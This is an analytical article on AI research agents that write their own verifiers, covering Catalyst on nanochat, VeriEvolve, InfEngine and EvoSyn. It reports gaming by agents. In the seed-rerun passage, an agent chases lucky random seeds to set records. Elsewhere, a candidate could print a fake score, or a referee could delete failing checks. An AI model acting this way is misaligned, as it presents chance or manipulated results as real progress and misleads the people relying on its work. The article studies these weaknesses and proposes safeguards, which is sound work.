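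The result is val_bpb (validation bits per byte), a form of validation loss that measures the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the held-out text. Because the loss is measured per byte, it can be compared fairly between models that divide text into different tokens. Unlike in the AlphaEvolve fine-tuning example, any extra training data has to fit into the same five minutes.

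In one overnight session, an agent working for Karpathy lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697. It had started by applying improvements from an earlier session.

Imbue gave Catalyst the goal of improving the setup in train.py to "get the lowest possible val_bpb value". The verification instructions were a single sentence: "Running the training script will output its val_bpb value at the end." The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. After 340 experiments, Catalyst had reached a val_bpb of 0.9361, and the score was still improving when Imbue stopped the run.

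Imbue's headline claim is that Catalyst improved nanochat three times as much as a regular AutoResearch agent. The regular agent's result is the average of three runs that another company, Weco AI, reported. The ratio depends on the comparison runs. If Catalyst started from about the same value as Karpathy's agent, its gain of 0.062 is a little over twice that agent's 0.028.

Catalyst also beat the best result that the company Recursive Superintelligence had reported on an H100. Imbue cautions that Recursive switched to a different chip partway through, so its search might have kept improving on the H100. Recursive also reported elapsed time instead of the number of experiments, so Imbue estimated that number for its chart. Imbue acknowledges that Recursive's system could be more efficient.

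The most informative comparison is with a simplified, "linear" version of Catalyst, which used the same language model, hardware and prompts but had a single strand and no evolutionary mechanisms. It did significantly worse. The evolutionary mechanisms therefore probably account for much of the difference, but the test removed them all together, so it can't show which ones matter. Imbue describes a single run of each version.

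Independent runs of such a search can end with similar scores. *AutoScientists* (2026), which presents another multi-agent system, reports three runs on the nanochat task that ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795. If Catalyst's runs vary as little, luck explains almost none of its lead over Karpathy's agent. The AutoScientists runs stopped after 62 to 75 experiments, so their higher scores do not show that the system is worse than Catalyst.

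Counting experiments also leaves out the cost of tokens. Catalyst has several agents propose, rank and interpret experiments, and Imbue warns that this can use a lot of tokens but gives no token counts for the run. Using more tokens to run fewer experiments makes sense when each one takes hours on expensive hardware. With five-minute experiments, a simpler system might do better if it could spend the same money on more of them.

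### What the agents had to translate

The run tests Catalyst's search much more than its ability to turn a goal into a verifier. Imbue's wording names the file to change, the quantity to measure and the direction of improvement. The script already computes the quantity and prints it. A verifier for this goal needs little more than the following:

```
verify(train.py):
    run train.py
    read val_bpb from the end of its output
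    return val_bpb            # lower is better
```

Unlike in the delivery and persuasion examples, the agents don't have to choose a measure, weigh one aim against another or work out what the user left unsaid. A harder test would be to ask them for a model that "predicts text better" and let them choose the measure, the test data and the training limit. Someone could then check whether their verifier ranked candidates in the same order as val_bpb.

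Even this easy translation can produce a verifier that is open to cheating, because the search rewrites train.py, and train.py prints the score. If the verifier relies on the printed number, a candidate could print 0.5 without training anything. A circle-packing verifier that accepts the candidate's own total has the same weakness. A safer verifier would time the training, load the trained model, and calculate val_bpb with code that the search can't edit. Imbue does not describe the verifier its agents wrote, so it's unclear whether it has any of these safeguards.

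### New seeds for the same program

The linear version exposed another gap between the goal and the measurement. After its agent concluded that it had run out of ideas, it began rerunning an identical program with different random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates random values such as a model's initial weights. Runs that differ only in their seeds usually end with slightly different scores, so a rerun could set a record by chance, without any improvement to the program. In a note that Imbue quotes, the agent described another such rerun as "the only record-advancing action".

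Imbue sees this as a kind of tunnel vision common in today's language models. Once they have settled on a conclusion, they struggle to question it, even after Catalyst has cleared everything except their saved notes. The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when agents worked on the nanoGPT speedrun, a related competition to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI's Codex sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

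But the agent was also right about the score, because the goal was the lowest possible val_bpb and a lucky seed does lower it. Imbue wanted a better training setup, which a lucky seed doesn't provide. The reruns are therefore a mild form of reward hacking, which is possible when a verifier accepts one run per candidate.

Reruns can look like steady progress. If 100 runs differ only by chance, each is equally likely to be the best. The second run therefore has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record, and so on. The expected number of records is

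1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

The search would report about four improvements on average without any change to the program, not counting the first run, which automatically sets a record. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on an image-recognition task and found it surprisingly easy to get a result far above the average, even though most results were close together.

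A model that does unusually well on one set of test data because of its seed tends to be about average on another, so a lucky run may not help even someone who needs only one finished model. And the aim of AutoResearch is a better way to train, which should work with any seed.

For nanochat, the effect is probably small compared with Catalyst's total gain. The three AutoScientists results have a standard deviation of 0.0010. This is the spread between whole searches, and the spread between seeds for one setup could be larger or smaller. If the seed spread is about the same, the best of 340 equally good runs would score about 0.003 below the mean on average, while Catalyst finished 0.034 below Karpathy's agent.

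Noise matters more for individual changes. *AutoScientists* describes an improvement of 0.0048 in one of its runs as a large late jump, and the gap between its best and worst runs was only 0.0018. When gains are this small, noise can easily make a change that did nothing look like an improvement. In Catalyst, the strands would then build their theories on a false result. Prime Intellect also reports that real improvements in nanoGPT speedruns are hard to tell from seed noise.

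Fixing one seed for every candidate gives the same program the same score each time, as Google Cloud requires, but it does not solve the problem. If the search can edit the file containing the seed, the seed becomes one more setting to tune. Even if it can't, a trivial change elsewhere in the program can alter the result much as a new seed would. The verifier needs to choose several seeds itself and average the scores. Using four seeds halves the random error but raises the training time for 340 five-minute experiments from about 28 hours to 113.

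*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems that needs fewer runs because it tests most candidates only once. The system first runs one unchanged setup with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It then runs each new candidate once and treats any difference smaller than this variation as noise. It reruns the best candidate with new seeds and credits the improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin and the candidate meets the constraints with every seed. The nanoGPT speedrun similarly requires people to show that a result exceeds a statistical noise threshold before it counts.

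evo leaves this problem until later. Its instructions ask the agent to decide how large an improvement has to be to count, but tell it not to test during setup whether the benchmark gives the same score twice. The agent only notes whether it expects the scores to vary. Its first threshold is therefore a guess, and the search may already have kept several lucky candidates before anyone measures the noise.

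## VeriEvolve: generated verifiers measured against trusted ones

Neither Imbue nor evo's developers report how often agent-written verifiers are right. Measuring this requires a trusted verifier, made independently for the same goal and kept out of the search. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had agents write verifiers for tasks that already had trusted ones, and counted how often the two gave different verdicts. This is the most direct measurement so far of whether an agent can turn an instruction into a working verifier.

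### Tasks with trusted verifiers

The tasks come from MCPMark, a benchmark of 127 tasks for agents that work with other software. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools.) The tasks involve folders of files, PostgreSQL databases, web pages, GitHub code repositories and Notion, an online service for shared notes and tables. In one, the agent has to collect contact details from a folder of files into a single table. Each task has an instruction, a starting state and a script that checks the state the agent leaves behind.

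*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each task took three to five hours of expert work, including the script, which averages 210 lines. The whole benchmark would therefore have taken about 380 to 635 hours. A coding agent drafted the MCPMark scripts, although Li and colleagues describe such scripts as hand-written. An expert then did each task, ran the script on the result and corrected the script. The expert also changed the result in various ways to see whether the script still gave the right verdict.

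This checking and the later reviews by other experts are good reasons to trust the scripts, but some mistakes may have survived. The model card *Kimi K2.7 Code* reports results on a newer edition, MCPMark-Verified, for which people re-checked every task. When a generated verifier disagrees with MCPMark's script, the error is probably in the generated verifier.

Li and colleagues give their agents the instruction, the starting state and a read-only view of the environment. For a file task, the view lets a program list folders, read files and look up their sizes. The generated verifier examines the final state through this view. It returns a pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1 for partial success, and the outcome of each check.

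### Three stages

Before the search begins, VeriEvolve has Claude write a verifier and the states to test it on, in a single session. Claude first invents a handful of test states, including at least one that is correct, one that is plainly wrong, and usually some that are nearly correct but break a single requirement. It labels each state as correct or wrong from the instruction alone, and an ordinary program builds the states in copies of the starting folder. Claude then writes the verifier, and another program runs it on the test states and reports any wrong verdicts. Claude revises the verifier until it accepts at least 90% of the correct states and rejects at least 80% of the nearly correct ones. VeriEvolve then freezes the verifier so that it can't change while the search compares candidates.

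The second stage searches over workflows, which are sets of prompts that take an agent through five steps: understanding the task, planning, carrying out the plan, inspecting the result and finishing off. The system stores several versions of the prompts for each step, and each workflow uses one version per step. An agent follows the workflow in a fresh copy of the environment, and the verifier scores the final state. A language model then reads the scores and the failed checks and writes new versions of the prompts. Most searches tried five workflows per round for up to 15 rounds, and stopped early once a result passed.

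Li and colleagues ran the search separately with a strong agent, Claude Sonnet, and a weaker one, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai. They used the difference in ability for the third stage, which revises the verifier. It starts with a result from GLM-5.2 that the generated verifier wrongly accepted, and works as follows:

1. A program lists the differences between this result and one from Claude that passed.
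2. For each difference that matters under the instruction, a language model designs a pair of test states. One contains the difference and the other doesn't, while everything else stays the same.
3. The model revises the verifier so that it rejects the first state and accepts the second.
4. A program checks that the revised verifier accepts Claude's result, rejects GLM-5.2's, and gives the same verdicts as before on all earlier test states. If so, VeriEvolve freezes it and restarts the search with GLM-5.2.

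### Mirroring a folder

The file task structure_mirror shows how a verifier can pass all its tests and still have a hole. The agent must reproduce the directories of a folder called complex_structure in a new folder, without copying the contents of the files. It also has to follow these rules:

- Leave out any directory that directly contains more than two files.
- Add "_processed" to directory names that contain a digit, and keep other names as they are.
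- Put a file called placeholder.txt in every empty directory of the mirror, with the directory's absolute path in it.

Claude made five test states. One was a complete and correct mirror, and another had no mirror at all. The three nearly correct states broke one rule each: names with digits lacked the suffix, a directory with too many files was still there, or the placeholders were missing. The verifier contained five kinds of check, roughly as follows:

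```
verify(final state):
    the mirror folder exists
    names with a digit end in "_processed"
    directories with too many files are absent
    names without a digit are unchanged
    placeholder.txt exists in 5 listed directories   # 8 need one
```

The last check covers only five of the eight directories that need a placeholder. The test states could not reveal this because the only one that tested placeholders omitted all eight, so checking five directories was enough to detect the failure.

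GLM-5.2 then produced a mirror that lacked one directory and several placeholders. The verifier didn't check for these, so it accepted the mirror, but MCPMark's script rejected it. A comparison with Claude's mirror found three groups of differences: missing directories, missing placeholders, and directories left empty. From these, the model made six new test states and added three lines to the verifier, one for each directory it had failed to check. The revised verifier gave the right verdict on all 11 test states. When the search started again, GLM-5.2 produced a mirror that both verifiers accepted.

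The repair was narrow: the three new lines, like the original verifier, don't forbid extra files. In two other runs on the same task, GLM-5.2 made a mirror with 11 extra placeholder files, and a verifier already revised once accepted it. Comparing results reveals only the mistakes that the weak agent happens to make. The deeper fault was arguably that the verifier relied on a list of paths, which could be incomplete, instead of walking through the original folder and applying the rules to each directory.

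The comparison can also pick up differences that the agent did not cause. After GLM-5.2 had succeeded in the main run, file-synchronisation software created a duplicate directory in the working copy of its result. VeriEvolve treated the duplicate as the agent's mistake, added a check for it and ran 15 more rounds of search, which used 3.36 million tokens. Li and colleagues exclude these rounds from their results.

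### Why 141 out of 141 says little

VeriEvolve produced a verifier for each of the 30 file tasks, along with 141 test states. Of these states, 34 were correct and 107 were wrong, including 62 that were nearly correct. Li and colleagues then ran MCPMark's scripts on the same states, and the verdicts matched those of the generated verifiers on all 141.

This shows that Claude understood the instructions well enough to build correct and incorrect results and label them properly, but not that the verifiers check everything the instructions require. As with evo's held-out test cases, the same author wrote the verifier and the tests, so both could have the same gaps.

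The tests were also few and often easy. A verifier that rejected everything would have agreed with MCPMark's scripts on 107 of the 141 states. For nine tasks, none of the wrong states was a near miss. For 26 of the 30 tasks, Claude made only one correct state, so there was little chance of catching a verifier that accepts only one way of doing the task. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate verifiers for web agents, includes "legal alternatives" as well as failures in its tests.

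The two agents' searches were a better test because the agents worked on the real tasks and made mistakes that Claude had not planned. Li and colleagues collected 122 different final states from these searches and ran both verifiers on each.

| | MCPMark's script accepts | MCPMark's script rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Generated verifier accepts | 41 | 3 |
| Generated verifier rejects | 6 | 72 |

The verdicts agree on 113 of the 122 states, or 92.6%. Three of the 44 accepted states are false acceptances, and six of the 47 correct states are false rejections.

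The results look worse when counted by verifier. The false acceptances occurred on three tasks and the false rejections on four others, so at least seven of the 30 verifiers had a fault, although all 30 had passed all their own tests. Some of the other 23 were barely tested, since the agents' searches left only one distinct final state for five tasks.

The 122 states are not a random sample either, because VeriEvolve saved only the state that its verifier ranked highest in each round. A correct result that received a low score was left out if another result in the same round scored higher, so false rejections may be more common than six in 47.

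The number of false acceptances also depends on which agent does the task. The same generated verifiers accepted a final result from Claude on all 30 file tasks, and every one was correct. They accepted 21 from GLM-5.2, of which three were wrong, and nine from an older model, GLM-4.5, of which two were wrong. A strong agent usually puts a placeholder in every empty directory even if the verifier doesn't check for one, so the missing check rarely causes a false acceptance. An error rate measured with one agent may therefore be too low for a weaker agent, or for a much longer search that has more chances to exploit a missing check.

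### What the search gained

The generated verifiers were good enough to guide a search. GLM-5.2 solved 6 of the 30 file tasks with the best of its initial workflows and 18 after the search, as judged by MCPMark's scripts. It gained 12 tasks and lost none, which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude went from 27 to 30, a gain too small to rule out chance.

| Agent | Accepted by generated verifier, before → after | Accepted by MCPMark's script, before → after |
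|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 → 21 | 6 → 18 |
| Claude | 24 → 30 | 27 → 30 |

For Claude, the generated verifiers registered six new successes. In three of these tasks, MCPMark's script had accepted Claude's first result, and the search continued only because the generated verifier had wrongly rejected it. The false rejections led to extra attempts, but Claude eventually found a result that both verifiers accepted.

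A false rejection could do more harm with a weaker agent. In the task gradebased_score, the verifier rejected three different correct results from Claude before it accepted one. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the same task in all 15 rounds, so the search had no partial success to build on. MCPMark's script also rejected GLM-5.2's final result, but a verifier that gave more credit in earlier rounds might have helped the agent.

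Li and colleagues ran each search once. They compared the final result with the best result from the first round, not with a system that makes the same number of attempts without improving its workflows. GLM-5.2 had up to 75 attempts in a full search, compared with five in the first round, so some of the gain may come from trying more often. This weakens the case for the search method more than for the verifiers, because picking a correct result out of 75 attempts still requires a way to recognise one.

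### Three repairs

Besides structure_mirror, GLM-5.2's false acceptances came from the uppercase and debugging tasks. In uppercase, the agent has to make uppercase copies of some files and count their words. The generated verifier ignored leading and trailing whitespace, so it accepted files that differed from the correct ones only in the final line break. MCPMark's script requires an exact match. Many people would not care about a final line break, so it's debatable whether the generated verifier was wrong or just more lenient than MCPMark's. The generated verifier was also one of the nine whose tests included no near miss.

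The verifier for debugging had a more serious fault, because it didn't check that the corrected code was there. Claude failed four times to rewrite this verifier without further help. It succeeded within two or three attempts once it was given a correct and an incorrect state to compare and was limited to a small change. The pair probably helps because it isolates what the verifier has to detect, whereas the complete results of two agents may differ in many irrelevant ways.

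The revisions removed all three false acceptances. GLM-5.2 then solved structure_mirror but not the other two tasks, where it kept making mistakes that the revised verifiers caught. Designing the new tests and revising the verifiers used about 64,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total for this stage. Rerunning the search used nearly all the rest.

Li and colleagues did not record how long the original 30 verifiers took to write, so their results don't show how much time the method saves compared with the three to five hours of expert work that MCPMark needed for each task and script. If the method needed only a few minutes of a person's time per task, the saving would be large, but the experiment also used the expert-written scripts to find out which of the generated ones were wrong.

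### Databases and online services

Verifiers were harder to write for the database tasks. VeriEvolve produced one for 18 of the 21 PostgreSQL tasks. For the other three, the read-only view did not show enough of the database to tell success from failure. The 18 verifiers agreed with MCPMark's scripts on 115 of 120 test states. As with the file tasks, most of the test states (98) were wrong, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Li and colleagues required at least 85% agreement on each task before using a verifier in a search, and 15 of the 18 met that threshold.

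Both agents solved the same three of these 15 tasks. Claude solved them in the first round, while GLM-5.2 needed 2, 7 and 11 rounds of improvement and used 5 to 32 times as many tokens. All six accepted results were correct. On the other 12 tasks, neither agent produced a result that the generated verifier accepted.

MCPMark's results cast some doubt on Li and colleagues' view that these failures come from the limits of the agents and the search. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved each of the 21 database tasks at least once in four attempts. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the Claude in VeriEvolve, solved 15 of them. Li and colleagues left six of the 21 tasks out of the search, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have solved at least nine of the remaining 15 in four attempts. The newer Claude solved three in 15 rounds.

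Tighter limits may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues gave Claude ten minutes and 40 steps per attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed an hour and 100 steps. The generated verifiers may also have rejected correct results. In an earlier trial, one rejected valid data because it handled only two of the number types that PostgreSQL can return, a fault that Li and colleagues fixed before the main runs. MCPMark's scripts could show whether any of the 24 final results from the unsolved tasks were correct, but Li and colleagues report only that the generated verifiers did not accept them.

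With web pages and online services, the main difficulty was seeing the result at all:

- **Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser.** Li and colleagues took on four tasks and had to exclude two. One was to pass Turnstile, a check that a visitor is human, which leaves no reliable sign of success for a verifier to read. For the other, they had no independent source for the right answer. Of the two remaining tasks, both agents passed one and failed the other. The pass proves little, because the trusted check for that task mostly covers the format of the output and the number of rows.
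- **Notion.** They attempted 23 tasks, and only two verifiers qualified for a search. On another task, a verifier that fell short of the 85% requirement accepted a wrong result from Claude. Its agreement with MCPMark's script was 75%, and it dropped to 50% when Notion's data began to arrive with dates and people in a different format.
- **GitHub.** They attempted 23 tasks but did not finish the study, and one verifier qualified. In the first searches every candidate scored zero, because the verifier contacted the live service and ran out of time before it got an answer. Once it read a saved copy instead, Claude solved the task in the first round.

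The GitHub zeros came from the way the verifier fetched its data, although they looked like failures by the agent. The Notion verifier also got worse without any change to its code. Neither problem has much to do with understanding an instruction, and neither arises with a folder of files on the same machine, so the file results are probably close to the best case for this method.

### Finding errors without a trusted verifier

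The search never used MCPMark's scripts to rank workflows, and no agent received the scripts' code or verdicts. But between runs, Li and colleagues used the scripts to decide which verifiers were good enough for a search, which accepted results were wrong and needed a repair, and whether Claude's result was a safe reference for that repair. Someone with a new goal would have to make these decisions without such scripts.

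The first of these decisions made no difference for the file tasks, because all 30 verifiers agreed with the scripts on every test state. Choosing the repairs mattered much more. The generated verifiers had accepted 21 of GLM-5.2's results. Three of those were wrong, and nobody would have identified them without MCPMark's scripts.

The separation was also looser when Claude first wrote the verifiers. The workspace rules forbade reading MCPMark's scripts, but no technical barrier prevented it. MCPMark dates from 2025, so Claude may also have seen the scripts in training. Either would inflate the 141 out of 141 result. The forgotten directories in structure_mirror suggest that Claude did not simply copy the scripts, at least in that task.

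Li and colleagues used their existing data to test whether disagreement between the two agents could replace the scripts. They compared each of GLM-5.2's 21 accepted results with Claude's accepted result for the same task, and flagged the task if the two differed. They also tried narrower rules.

| Flag the task if the results differ in | Tasks flagged (of 21) | False acceptances caught (of 3) | Correct results flagged (of 18) |
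|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Anything except line breaks at the end | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| File contents, apart from such line breaks | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Missing, extra or empty directories and files | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Something that only Claude's result contains | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The broadest rule was bound to catch all three errors, because a wrong result from GLM-5.2 cannot be the same as a correct one from Claude. The experiment's new finding is the number of false alarms, which is high at ten out of 18 because two correct results often differ, for instance in the wording of a file. The narrower rules raise fewer false alarms, but each misses at least one error.

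The broad rule is still somewhat useful as a guide for a person, since it cuts the results to inspect from 21 to 13. It would be riskier as an automatic trigger, because VeriEvolve would treat Claude's version as the standard and might add checks that reject other correct results. VeriEvolve's safeguards should make it ignore differences that the instruction doesn't make relevant, but Li and colleagues did not test them on the ten false alarms.

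The rule also needs a correct result from the strong agent. Claude supplied one for all 30 file tasks but for only three of the 15 database tasks. If both agents make the same mistake, their results match and the mistake goes undetected. If only Claude's result is wrong, a revision based on it could build the mistake into the verifier. This could have happened with the Notion task, which produced the only one of Claude's 36 accepted results across all environments that MCPMark's script rejected. Li and colleagues did not test how a wrong reference affects a revision.

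*OpenComputer* (2026), which presents a system for testing agents on desktop software, uses a different trigger for revising verifiers. For each application, a strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks, and the system saves the final states. It then compares the generated verifier's verdict on each state with a separate reference judgement. If they disagree and the verifier is at fault, the system revises the verifier and reruns it on the same saved state until they agree or the budget runs out. The revision may not change the task or the expected outcome. This approach needs only one agent and can catch both false rejections and false acceptances, whereas VeriEvolve's third stage starts only from a false acceptance. But any mistakes in the reference judgement carry over to the revised verifier.

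## InfEngine and EvoSyn: repairing and selecting generated verifiers

If a generated verifier rejects a generated solution, at least one of them is wrong, but a person can't tell which without a trusted verifier such as MCPMark's scripts.

The verifier could easily be wrong. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) reports that only 60% to 73% of test cases written by language models were correct, depending on the model and the benchmark. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as circular, because judging the tests requires correct solutions, and identifying those requires correct tests.

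InfEngine tries to repair a generated verifier by having a language model rewrite both the verifier and the solution until they agree. EvoSyn generates many solutions and many verifiers, runs every verifier on every solution, and keeps the verifiers that best separate strong solutions from weak ones.

### How InfEngine repairs both programs

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InfEngine*, present a system for infrared radiation computing, which covers calculations such as how sensitive an infrared detector is or which molecule produced a given spectrum. The user describes a problem in words, and several agents write a program for it using a library of 270 existing tools. They work as follows:

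1. An agent decides whether the task needs one correct result (an assistant task) or the best score possible (an optimisation task). It splits the request for an optimisation task into a task description, a goal and a reference answer.
2. A solving agent plans the solution, writes it, and debugs it until it runs without errors.
3. Another agent writes the verifier. It plans the verifier first for an optimisation task, but for an assistant task it works directly from the required output format.
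4. The verifier examines the solution's output. If this causes an error, a language model called the referee works out whether the solution, the verifier or the connection between them is at fault, and returns corrected versions of both programs.
5. The referee's work ends when the verifier runs without an error, or when the number of attempts reaches a limit.

A published verifier for an assistant task rejects a wrong result by raising an error, so the referee would treat a justified rejection like a crash. Deleting the failed check would be an easy way to remove the error.

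Ding and colleagues call this danger "spurious co-optimization" and impose two integrity constraints. The solution must still work for the general problem, and the verifier must stay faithful to the original task. They state these constraints only in general terms and describe no program that enforces them. The referee receives the task, both programs, the output and the error message, but not the reference answer.

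For an optimisation task, the verifier then becomes the scoring function of an evolutionary search. The score of a program c is

f(c) = E(output of c, reference answer)

where E is the generated verifier, which stays the same throughout the search. In the main experiments, InfEngine kept up to five programs and ran for ten generations.

### With and without a reference answer

The reference answer for an optimisation task comes from the user's question. In one example, the program predicts the structures of molecules from their infrared spectra. The goal is top-10 accuracy, the share of molecules whose true structure is among the program's first ten guesses. The verifier only has to compare the guesses with the true structures. The search raised top-10 accuracy from 0.270 to 0.535, largely by switching to a tool that uses only the spectrum.

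The final program also returned 20 guesses per molecule instead of ten. This is harmless if the verifier counts only the first ten, as Ding and colleagues' description implies. A verifier that counted all 20 would reward the program for guessing more often.

Assistant tasks have no reference answer, so the verifier can check only whether the output looks reasonable. One verifier checks that the current from an infrared detector is positive and in the picoampere to microampere range. That range covers a factor of a million, so a result near the middle could be wrong by a factor of several hundred and still pass.

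Another task asks for a chart comparing two predicted infrared spectra of ethanol. Its verifier checks that the input file exists and that the result is a colour image file that isn't nearly black. It doesn't check the spectra, so an unrelated colour photo would pass, as would a blank chart, because its background is white. The solution program plots a spectrum only if the spectrum has data in the right range, so if both calculations returned nothing usable, the program could produce a blank chart and still pass.

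### What InfEngine's tests show

Ding and colleagues tested InfEngine on 200 tasks (165 assistant and 35 optimisation). Each task took experts about an hour and a half, including writing a trusted verifier.

The paper's headline pass rate of 92.7% measures only whether programs ran without errors. With the language model Qwen3-8B, 90.7% of the programs for assistant tasks ran. The formula for the overall score implies that the trusted verifiers accepted about 74% of all the programs for these tasks. Nearly one in five of the programs that ran therefore gave a wrong result, although InfEngine had generated a verifier for each task. Ding and colleagues do not report how many of these wrong results the generated verifiers accepted.

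They also removed parts of the system. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks and leaves out ties. All the scores came from the trusted verifiers.

| Part added | Tasks | Better with it | Worse with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated verifier and referee | 165 assistant | 30 | 20 |
| Generated verifier and referee | 35 optimisation, original inputs | 14 | 11 |
| Generated verifier and referee | 35 optimisation, new inputs | 13 | 12 |
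| Evolutionary search | 165 assistant | 25 | 20 |
| Evolutionary search | 35 optimisation, original inputs | 25 | 8 |
| Evolutionary search | 35 optimisation, new inputs | 19 | 12 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the verifier agent "establishes a reliable correctness criterion", but a split of 30 to 20 is too close to support this. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

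The fourth row gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. According to Ding and colleagues, the evolutionary search runs only on optimisation tasks, so both versions should have treated the assistant tasks identically, but they differed on 45 of them.

The result of 25 to 8, on the tasks with reference answers, is much stronger. The search used only the generated verifiers but usually improved the score from the trusted ones, so the generated verifiers must often have ranked programs sensibly. On new inputs the advantage shrank to 19 to 12, which could be chance.

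### EvoSyn's search for good tests

EvoSyn (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces training data for language models. Each item pairs a problem with a program that checks answers to it. A language model generates new problems, with 16 solutions and 16 tests for each. Each test is a whole verifier, usually containing several cases. EvoSyn runs every solution on every test, for a total of 256 runs per problem, and records which pass.

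A short program called a filtering strategy then ranks the solutions and tests from this record. EvoSyn finds the strategy itself by evolutionary search, using a small set of seed problems for which people have written tests. For each seed problem, a strategy must meet two criteria:

- The solution it ranks highest passes the human-written test.
- The human-written test and the generated test it ranks highest give the same verdict on the best solution, and also on the worst one.

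A strategy's score is the share of seed problems on which it meets both. The initial strategy, which favoured tests that many solutions passed, scored 48%. Within 20 rounds, the search found one that scored more than ten points higher. A strategy scoring 60% would still fail on four in ten seed problems, although some of those failures may occur because none of the 16 solutions was correct.

The best strategy fits in two lines:

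solution's score = share of the tests it passes

test's score = average score of the solutions that pass it − average score of those that fail it

This formula no longer favours tests that every solution passes, which are useless for ranking. EvoSyn also discards any problem whose tests produce no differences in ranking. Du and colleagues looked at 25 of these discarded problems and found that nearly all were trivial.

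They then trained small language models on the resulting data and, for comparison, trained the same models with tests picked at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for programming problems and AgentBench-OS for operating system tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Random tests | Selected tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-4B | 17.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
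| LiveCodeBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| AgentBench-OS | Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| AgentBench-OS | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| AgentBench-OS | Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 32.8 | 44.9 |

Selected tests beat random ones in all six comparisons, but random tests account for more than half of every gain. Du and colleagues used the same 129 AgentBench-OS tasks as seed problems and for the final evaluation, so the generated problems may resemble the evaluation tasks. This makes the differences between the last two columns more informative than the total gains.

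These results show that selection produces more useful training data, but they do not establish how many of the selected tests were correct, and Du and colleagues give no figure for the new problems. A peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2026 as *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis*.

### Three programs against three tests

A small example shows how agreement can expose a bad test. Suppose the goal is "Count the parcels that arrived late", and the person means later than the promised time. A language model writes three programs:

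- Program A counts parcels that arrived after the promised time, which is correct.
- Program B also counts parcels that arrived exactly on time.
- Program C counts every parcel.

It also writes three tests:

- Test 1 has one parcel two hours late and one early, and expects 1.
- Test 2 has one parcel exactly on time, and expects 0.
- Test 3 has two late parcels and one early one. The model has miscounted, so the test expects 3 instead of 2.

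| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | pass | pass | fail | 0.67 |
| Program B | pass | fail | fail | 0.33 |
| Program C | fail | fail | pass | 0.33 |
| Test's score | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | |

EvoSyn's formula ranks the correct program first and gives the faulty test a negative score, without any outside information. This works because the mistakes are unrelated. Only the worthless program C passes test 3, so the other tests outweigh that test's result.

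Now suppose the model tends to read "late" as "after the promised day". Program D follows this reading and replaces program B. The model writes new tests, two of which contain the same misreading:

- Test 4 has one parcel two days late and one early, and expects 1.
- Test 5 has one parcel an hour late on the promised day, and expects 0.
- Test 6 has three parcels a few hours late on the promised day, and expects 0.

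| | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | pass | fail | fail | 0.33 |
| Program D | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| Program C | fail | fail | fail | 0.00 |
| Test's score | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | |

The formula now ranks the wrong program first and the two wrong tests above the correct one. The table doesn't show the mistake, because the results would be the same if the person had meant "after the promised day".

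### When agreement is evidence

Sun and colleagues work out when agreement can identify good tests. They measure how well a test separates correct programs from wrong ones by

δ = P(a correct program passes) − P(a wrong program passes)

A test with a negative δ is misleading. Nobody can calculate δ without knowing which programs are correct, so Sun and colleagues leave out one test, rank the programs by the remaining tests, and check whether the programs that pass the omitted test tend to rank higher. They prove that the agreement between the omitted test and the ranking is, on average, above chance if the test has a positive δ and below chance if it is misleading.

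The proof requires the remaining tests to rank correct programs above wrong ones more often than not. An average δ above 2√(ln 2 / m), where m is the number of tests, guarantees this. With 500 tests, roughly the number in Sun and colleagues' main experiments, the threshold is about 0.07. With EvoSyn's 16 tests it is 0.42, so correct programs would have to pass an average test 42 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A method can still work below the threshold, but the proof no longer applies.

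The proof also assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent, given whether the program is correct. A shared misreading breaks this assumption. Program D passes tests 5 and 6 for the same reason, so its two passes count as two votes for a single mistake.

Agreement helps when the assumptions hold well enough. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, one version of Sun and colleagues' method ranked a correct program first for 84.2% of problems, 3.7 percentage points more than counting the tests each program passed. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, wrote the programs and tests.

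### How often solutions and tests share errors

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this problem. They had five language models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and kept faulty programs that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. The models' own tests caught about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code, and 25% when written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

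Unlike VeriEvolve, InfEngine generates the solution before the verifier, which is the riskier order. Its verifier agent receives the solution's code and output, and a comment in the ethanol verifier mentions the file name that the solution uses.

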